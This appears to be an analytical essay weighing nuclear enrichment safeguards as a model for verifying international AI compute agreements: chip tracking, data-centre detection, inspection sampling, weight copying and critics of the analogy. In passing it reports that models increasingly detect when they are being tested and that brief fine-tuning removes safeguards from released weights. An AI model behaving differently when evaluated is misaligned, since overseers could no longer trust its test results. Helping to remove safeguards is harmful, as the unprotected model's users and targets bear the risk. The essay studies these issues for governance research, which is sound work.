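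In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advised governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would certify national rules, and only states that passed would receive advanced chips. The nuclear suppliers' demand for safeguards worked in much the same way. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also proposed a worldwide chip registry and identity checks on buyers.

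The most complete draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). To prevent AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with technical ways for outsiders to check what chips compute without seeing a company's secrets.

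| Part of the Additional Protocol | What exists for AI in 2026 | What is only proposed | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of sites and activities | Duties on developers of large models in the EU; no international list of data centres or chips | National declarations of data centres and chip stocks | Baker; Belfield; Scher and colleagues |
| Export reports | Monthly reports to the US government by some chip exporters | A registry that follows each chip from factory to data centre | Belfield; Al Ramiah and colleagues |
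| Short-notice access | No international right of access; Britain tests models by agreement with developers | Inspections of declared and suspected sites | Baker; Scher and colleagues |
| Environmental sampling | Cloud companies' usage records; security features in some chips | Secure logs, monitoring devices and repeat runs of declared work | Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| Judgement on a whole state | Nothing | A finding that a state has no hidden AI data centres | Baker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues |

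### Declarations and chip sales

Existing rules depend on what developers report about themselves. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and large computing clusters, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent way to check whether reported compute was accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. Even the nuclear safeguards that failed in Iraq went further, because inspectors measured the declared material themselves.

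Without any legal powers, researchers have assembled a partial list of AI chips and their owners. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It has located the buildings that hold only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking for the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those million chips would be enough for more than twenty-five of today's largest training runs, on the assumptions below.

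New chips should be much easier to follow than old ones, because so few companies make them or their main components. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, for example. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Baker suggests that inspectors at a chip factory could compare its output with its purchases of materials and watch what leaves the site. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a factory for the most advanced chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today.

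Inspectors would have the most trouble finding chips sold before an agreement. If they could track every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden stocks once, when the agreement began. But that search would start from declarations that a state might falsify. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration by analyzing samples in a laboratory, but chips would leave no residue to sample. Inspectors would instead have to compare a state's declaration with records of chip sales, many of which go through intermediaries in other countries. As algorithms improve, a hidden stock too small to train an advanced model today might also be large enough in three years.

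### How the hidden run shrinks

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. She reports that critics of the comparison often object that AI is digital and hard to detect. That is true of model weights, which fit on a storage device, but a large training run takes place in a building full of hot machines, and larger runs are easier to detect.

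The number of chips and the power needed to train a given capability can fall quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run uses 35% of that on average for 90 days. Each chip then contributes about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and dividing the compute a run needs by this number gives the number of chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws, assumed here to be 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, gives the total power. The table applies this calculation to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, using the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

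| Training compute for the same capability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (today) | about 37,000 | 51 MW |
| 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (after three years at threefold a year) | about 1,400 | 1.9 MW |
| 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP (after three years at sixfold a year) | about 170 | 0.24 MW |
| 2.4 × 10²² FLOP (after three years at 16-fold a year) | about 9 | 0.012 MW |

These rates may not last, but newer chips do more work per second and per watt, which the calculation leaves out. The American analysts who studied centrifuges in 1960 expected a small secret enrichment plant to need about four megawatts. A training run would need less than half that much power after three years at the slowest of these rates.

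### Finding a building from outside

Today's largest training runs resemble gaseous diffusion plants more than centrifuge plants. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. That is about 5,000 watts per square metre, half as much as a diffusion plant and about thirty times as much as a centrifuge plant. The building needs far more cooling equipment than others of its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

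This sign weakens quickly below 10 megawatts. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a facility with 100 chips can fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classified buildings from satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images, but they too would find no distinctive equipment to photograph at a small site.

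Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could examine a few hundred large sites but would struggle with tens of thousands. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day, which would make data centres harder to identify.

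On the assumptions in the table, a training run that needs 51 megawatts today would need less than 10 megawatts after about eighteen months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about eleven months if it improves sixfold. Satellites could therefore become unable to detect training runs for a particular capability before governments finish negotiating a treaty about it. These estimates assume that nobody tries to hide the site. If someone did, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

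Whether inspectors could find an illegal training run depends as much on the legal limit as on the technology. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same calculation, a run at the highest cap would need about 370,000 chips and over 500 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. A run at the lowest would need about 370 chips and half a megawatt. The strictest limit would prevent the most training, but breaches of it would be the hardest to detect from outside.

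### Counting chips at short notice

Inspectors could start counting chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a place they suspect. The Additional Protocol's usual 24 hours' notice might work for a large data centre, since its owner could not easily remove thousands of installed servers in a day.

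Scher and colleagues propose banning groups of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored buildings, which would make suspicious sites easier to judge. Inspectors who found a larger group would not have to work out what it was for, because having it there would itself break the treaty. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take more than five years to reach the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about three weeks to pass 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval. The 16-chip limit would catch many ordinary businesses and university laboratories, because 16 of these chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

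Inspectors could check whether an owner had removed declared chips by picking identifiers at random from the registry and asking to see those chips. If M of N chips are missing, the chance that n checks find none of the missing ones is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. Suppose the registry covered all 20.2 million chips. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors would need about 1,300 checks if 37,000 chips were missing, 33,000 if 1,400 were missing, and 270,000 if 170 were missing.

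Inspectors would have to repeat the checks every 90 days to catch a run of that length, so the last case would require more than a million checks a year. By comparison, Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA counts 140,000 items a year in its inventories. Inspectors could make fewer checks by concentrating on doubtful owners, but honest owners also lose and scrap equipment, so one missing chip would prove little. The method also cannot detect chips that were never registered.

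Baker expected AI inspections to cost less than nuclear inspections or about the same. He compared the IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres, only some of which held advanced AI chips. His estimate is reasonable for large sites, but if inspectors had to visit every data centre above 0.1 megawatts once a year, they would make three to ten times as many visits as the IAEA.

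### Checking what chips have computed

Baker found no obvious equivalent in AI for the uranium particles that inspectors look for at enrichment sites. After an owner removes chips from a room, it looks like any other room. With a complete registry of chip serial numbers, inspectors could trace a chip to its maker and first buyer in minutes, but they would have to find the chip first. Uranium particles can alert them to undeclared enrichment.

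Inspectors who have access to a chip need to know what it has been used for. Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much network traffic. Researchers have trained programs to recognise AI training from power and network measurements with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator trying to mislead them. The H100 also has built-in counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to withstand tampering.

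Baker and colleagues describe three proposed technical methods for collecting stronger evidence. Chips could keep secure records of their work, separate devices could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use to check whether it matched the declared work. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared computation on a machine that both sides trusted and compare the results.

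Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing time, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 79 million chip-hours at 35% use, so the centre could not complete one in that time. A run of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP would take only about 365,000 chip-hours, or 1.7% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitored sites to remain manageable as the required compute falls, because inspectors can watch each chip. That holds only if the monitoring accounts for nearly all chip-hours, and a method that is right 95% of the time may not be accurate enough.

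Most of this equipment is not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought one kind of secure monitoring device could be designed and tested in less than two years, then attached to existing chips. Ansari also cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to come into wide use. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time this estimate allows. Until the equipment is available, inspectors would need more physical access to data centres, the measure that data centre owners are likely to resist most.

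### Judging a whole state

An agency would have to combine all this evidence to certify that a country had no secret training. Scher and colleagues list supply records, mandatory reports, electricity data, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence. They propose letting the United States and China verify each other's conduct independently, because neither would rely on an international body alone.

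Nuclear experience suggests that information from intelligence agencies would matter most. Baker examined four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned about them mainly from foreign intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers it received after the Gulf War. An AI agency would probably depend on intelligence agencies too, and governments accused on the basis of secret tips would dispute them, as they have in nuclear cases.

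People who work on a secret project could also reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews easier to set up than technical monitoring because they need no new equipment. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A project with 37,000 chips needs builders, electricians, suppliers and many engineers, while one with 170 chips needs far fewer people. This source of evidence therefore also weakens as training becomes more efficient.

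Delays in access would also weaken inspections. Iran delayed access to two sites for about seven months in 2020, more than twice as long as the 90-day training run in the example. If the developer had copied the finished weights elsewhere by then, inspectors could prove a violation but could not undo it. A treaty would therefore need to require access within days, and governments would have to treat a refusal as a serious breach even without proof of training.

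### Commercial secrets and training across several sites

AI companies would worry that inspectors might steal their models or data. Baker replies that governments have accepted comparable risks. Nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and Russia have let each other's inspectors count warheads under covers that hid the design. This is a good answer for visits that only count chips, but a weaker one for checks on computation, where a leak could give away the finished model. Repeating declared work in private would require a computer that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

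A second objection is that developers may learn to divide one training run among several data centres, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips instead of buildings, and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites. They also suggest restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group could then still run a model for users, which requires little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. This restriction could be ready sooner than most other technical measures, but inspectors could apply it only to chips they knew about.

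The technical proposals also have a minimum scale. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. The example's 1,400-chip run is at the edge of that scope, and the 170-chip run is outside it.

Governments could try to keep up by lowering the legal limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise it whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than before. As with export limits, each revision would catch more ordinary owners. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which could slow the decline in the compute needed. But this would be even harder to verify, because a few people could develop a better method with very little computing equipment.

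## Where the comparison between enrichment and AI breaks down

Enrichment controls could delay weapons programmes because a bomb needs a physical material that somebody has to produce. Similar controls would work less well for AI, mainly because anyone holding a finished model can copy it and nobody knows how little computing a dangerous model needs. Critics also stress the lack of a clear line between peaceful and harmful uses, but AI shares this problem with enrichment. One difference favours control, because leading AI developers may be able to use their stronger models for defence.

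### Copying a finished model

A kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb, so a state that wants ten bombs has to enrich enough uranium for all ten. But an AI developer has to train a model only once, and everyone who gets the weights can then run it.

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for abuse, limit or cut off a customer, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses these powers over any downloaded copy. The new owner can remove the safety training, shrink the model to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to tools that let it act by itself, and pass on the result without the company's knowledge. According to Klyman and Piliero, a little extra training can remove common safeguards easily and cheaply.

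Nuclear-style accounting works poorly for model weights because they can be copied. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium because some of the material is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place. Copying also makes it much harder to verify that a state has given up a capability. Inspectors could check that Libya had handed over its centrifuges, but they could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Libya's centrifuge drawings already raised a milder form of this problem, because they were on compact disks that were easy to copy.

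A thief who copies a model's weights has a reason to keep them from others, while an open release makes them available to everyone at once. But a limited release can quickly become an open one. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

Khan stole a method, which Pakistan could use to make as much enriched uranium as it wanted and later to build better machines. Someone who steals an AI model's weights gets a finished model but may not learn how to train its successor. Stealing weights is therefore most dangerous when the model is new, and matters less as other developers catch up.

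The main argument for releasing weights anyway concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only repeats cheap and widely available capabilities adds very little risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a useful example, OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing it could add new biological capabilities, but open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had scored about as well.

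Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of releases. If developers compare each model only with the last one released, many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. Zhang also notes that these comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks, because open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a neglected language, check developers' claims and avoid depending on a few companies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* therefore proposes keeping weights open except for the most capable systems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, with decisions based on demonstrated safety. Under either scheme, a developer that released a model by mistake could not take it back.

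### No known minimum of compute

Dirac's formula fixes the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium, although a plant can reduce it by a limited amount if it uses more natural uranium and leaves more uranium-235 in the waste.

Inspectors and diplomats depend on this minimum. If they know how many centrifuges a state has and how much uranium it holds, they can calculate how soon it could have enough material for a bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran limited both so that producing enough would take about a year.

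Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because no theory gives the minimum compute that a capability requires. Inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre could estimate how long a dangerous training run would take with the methods they knew. A better method could cut that time to a tenth with the same chips, and the inspectors might not hear of it. Horowitz and Kahn, arguing against the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers, add that advanced chips may not limit the best models for long. They cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's fear that adding compute will stop producing breakthroughs.

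Training may still require some minimum amount of computation that nobody has found. Some of the best training methods seem to work only in large runs, and a user who wants millions of answers needs plenty of chips even if training took few. A limit on chips can therefore be useful for the few years in which the known methods need thousands of them, but it cannot give the long-term assurance that a limit on centrifuges gives.

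### Improvement within months

Iran began running its first full cascade in 2006, using a design that Urenco had abandoned before Khan stole it. Because old centrifuge designs remained useful for so long, rules that took years to write still applied to the machines in use. The Zangger Committee took nearly ten years to list the parts of a centrifuge, and six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it falls more than 700-fold in six years and about 59,000-fold in ten.

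In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) sees this speed of diffusion as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology. He thinks AI oversight must operate at "software speed" and work across borders, and that treaties like those used in arms control may be too slow.

Some of the delay in the nuclear case was political rather than technical. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. The United States, acting alone, has since revised a chip control in about a year. The difference in speed therefore weakens agreements that need dozens of states to consent to each change much more than it weakens national rules. An agreement could let a technical body change its numerical limits without a new negotiation, but governments would have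 to trust that body with decisions that affect their own companies.

### Private developers and their customers

Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Enrichment began in government plants, and four enterprises do nearly all commercial enrichment. States own most of these enterprises wholly or in large part, so when supplier governments agreed on conditions for selling enrichment plants, they were mostly restricting businesses they already controlled.

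AI companies have customers in every industry and make money by reaching as many as possible. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. A government that joined an AI cartel would give up far more trade than one that refused to sell centrifuges, so it would have a stronger reason to leave.

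Governments have faced the problem of private ownership in the nuclear industry too. The firms that supplied Pakistan were often private, and their governments failed to stop them because the law was weak. Governments have also long regulated nuclear power stations, including privately owned ones, and several works that Hatz reviews draw on this experience. One recommends requiring AI developers to show that their risks stay below a set limit before they go ahead, as nuclear operators must. Others look at nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance.

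A national regulator has no authority over a developer in another country, however. Klyman and Piliero suggest a rule like the one in the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. This would give governments a reason to supervise their own developers, but somebody would still have to prove which company's model caused the harm. That would be especially difficult if other people had modified the model after its release.

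### Peaceful and dangerous uses

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has cooperation agreements based on this distinction with nearly 50 countries. An AI system that helps chemists design drugs, however, might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

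Röhrlich disagrees with this account of nuclear history. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line lay, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. She adds that they adopted the controls that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

The history of enrichment supports her. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment levels. Some research reactors, including those inspectors visited in Iraq, have run on highly enriched uranium, so even bomb-grade material has had peaceful uses. India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

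Nuclear negotiators could define their limits by something a laboratory can measure, the share of uranium-235. AI officials have to rely on tests of what a model can do, which are much less conclusive. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

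The comparison is weaker for safeguards than for export controls. The IAEA can conclude from its measurements that a state's declared uranium is still in peaceful use. An AI inspector could confirm that a developer had run certain tests, but could not give a comparable assurance about the model.

Horowitz and Kahn raise a related problem about what the lines would separate. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position, so other governments care a great deal whether it has one. AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves, and there is no obvious moment when a country "has" it. The treaty could divide states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but an AI treaty would have no such event to refer to.

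Particular dangers may still have thresholds, since a model either gives someone enough help to carry out a certain attack or does not. Many AI companies have adopted safety policies based on this idea, which require stronger precautions once a model reaches a given level of ability, but it is difficult to decide when a model has reached that level.

### What followers still have to learn

Pakistan and Iran took years to turn their centrifuge drawings into working plants, and Libya never completed one, partly because drawings do not convey the skills of the people who made them. AI developers have tacit knowledge too. Companies get very different performance from the same compute, which suggests that some of them know things the others do not.

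Developers trying to catch up in AI can learn much faster than centrifuge programs could. DeepSeek and many others publish their methods in detail, and staff move between companies. A small developer can also ask an existing model to write and correct its code, while Libya's technicians had far fewer people to ask after their foreign expert left. It is unclear how much time this saves in a large training run, where many faults appear only when thousands of chips are working together.

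Secrecy would probably not restore the old delay. Hatz describes two studies of secrecy in the 1940s. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had at best limited or ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concluded that key ideas would also leak from an AI project, even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would remain close behind. The 1960 agreement to classify centrifuge research was more likely to work, because the engineers still had unpublished know-how to protect.

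The suppliers' rule on "black box" plants has a closer counterpart in AI. A company that offers its model over the internet sells the output but keeps the model, as a supplier does when it sells an enrichment plant that the buyer cannot copy. But customers can train their own models on the answers they receive, while a buyer can learn almost nothing about building a centrifuge from enriched uranium.

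AI might also reduce the tacit knowledge needed for other weapons. On the biology test that OpenAI used before releasing gpt-oss, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But the test was written, and a model cannot give a beginner the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Horowitz and Kahn take the danger seriously but consider it uncertain. They compare it to the spread of physics doctorates, which can also make it easier for countries to build weapons of mass destruction but which nobody regulates like weapons.

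### Why governments might not hold back

Many states could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, often because an ally had promised to defend them. Governments have less reason to refuse advanced AI, which offers economic gains as well as military ones. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and Klyman and Piliero point out that it has not yet caused mass deaths. Several works in Hatz's review cite the lack of agreement about the danger as a reason an AI version of the IAEA would struggle.

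Several leading figures in the early nuclear age did not think they could stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to do so. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he also wanted to make nuclear technology more acceptable and draw public attention to its peaceful uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, 23 years after the bombing.

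The first plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, had failed long before that. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a shared interest in restraint. If they are right, a disaster alone might not produce a treaty.

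Some writers want to replace security guarantees with shared access. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. The closest nuclear precedent is the supply of reactor fuel to countries that agree not to enrich uranium. Fuel is a good substitute for an enrichment plant if a country only wants electricity, but a government that worries about spying or losing the service in a dispute would find access to a foreign model a weaker substitute for its own. Such a club could also create the resentment that the nuclear suppliers have faced for decades.

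This difference weakens the part of the nuclear system that depended least on inspectors. If more governments want the technology, limiting its spread depends more on export controls and inspections, and Kemp thought that export controls could only delay a determined state.

### Stronger models as a defence

The owner of a better nuclear weapon can threaten to retaliate, but cannot use it to stop a crude one from exploding or to make cities safer. A leading AI developer, by contrast, may be able to use its stronger model to repair software, as Pilz and colleagues expect. According to Zhang, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model instead of releasing it publicly because of the model's abilities in cyberattacks. A developer that restricts access in this way can let defenders use the model first.

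Delay is therefore more useful for AI than it was for enrichment. A few more years without an Iranian bomb helped only if diplomats used them, but software companies could fix specific faults in even a few months. The delay may be short, though. In December 2025, four months after OpenAI released GPT-5, DeepSeek released the weights of a model that scored higher on many reasoning tests.

Zhang doubts that defenders will benefit as much as attackers. An attacker needs only one method that defenders have failed to block. Attackers are also most likely to target important systems, whose owners may be unwilling to let unreliable AI tools change them. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

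### Who rejects the comparison and who narrows it

Hatz found that researchers used the nuclear comparison in four areas.

| Area | Nuclear history used | Typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Fission research and plans for international control, 1938 to 1951 | A crisis can briefly make radical proposals acceptable |
| Strategy between states | Deterrence, arms races and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Rivals may restrain each other, and states can control scarce inputs such as chips |
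| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Governments should combine features of several institutions and start verification with hardware |
| Safety rules within a country | Nuclear power regulation, liability law and incident reports | Existing methods can work if regulators adapt them |

Her review does not mention centrifuges, Khan's network, the supplier groups or the Additional Protocol. Some of the 43 works touch on it, and at least one discusses the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but she does not include this history among her lessons. Most of the works she describes deal with the invention of the bomb, the rivalry between states that had it, or the institutions that came later. The omission is surprising because the closest nuclear precedent for cheaper AI training is the spread of a cheaper way to enrich uranium, together with the controls whose designers failed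 to anticipate it.

Hatz argues that critics expect the wrong thing of the comparison, which can supply concepts, provide cautionary examples of failed policies and make bold proposals easier to discuss, even where the two technologies differ. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the comparison hard to refute, since both similarities and differences count as lessons. She also reports Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's warning that the nuclear age is a single case, so nobody can tell which of its features would recur.

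Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear system as a model for AI and would instead build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They fear that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from these more practical approaches. Klyman and Piliero also think the differences outweigh the similarities, but they keep two nuclear lessons: governments can control the supply of advanced chips, and rivals can share safety technology. They would like the United States and China to do for AI something comparable to what the United States did when it shared with the Soviet Union the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead.

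Others apply the comparison to only part of AI. Makrehchi limits it to risks that are irreversible and global, and uses the Industrial Revolution as his model for AI's effect on work. The journalist Derek Thompson, interviewing an AI developer, suggested that the comparison holds for the parts of AI that resemble weapons. A regulator would struggle to separate those parts from the rest, because the same model weights can produce both a spreadsheet and an attack on a computer network.

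People with a stake in the outcome make the broadest claims. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia wants to sell them chips. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such comparisons "stupid", arguing that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and nobody recommends atomic bombs to their family, Tom's Hardware reports. He also argued that China already has plenty of the type of computing used to train Mythos, NDTV reports.

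Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb. But the nuclear suppliers have controlled ordinary industrial goods since 1992, so a product's many harmless uses do not settle whether a government should restrict its most powerful versions. His claim about China's existing supply is more relevant, because a control achieves little if the buyer already has enough.

Vermeer (2024) usefully narrows the comparison in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. He thinks international controls like the nuclear ones may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking at the rules for genetic engineering. A capability can move from the first group to the second as training becomes cheaper or when a developer releases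 the weights.
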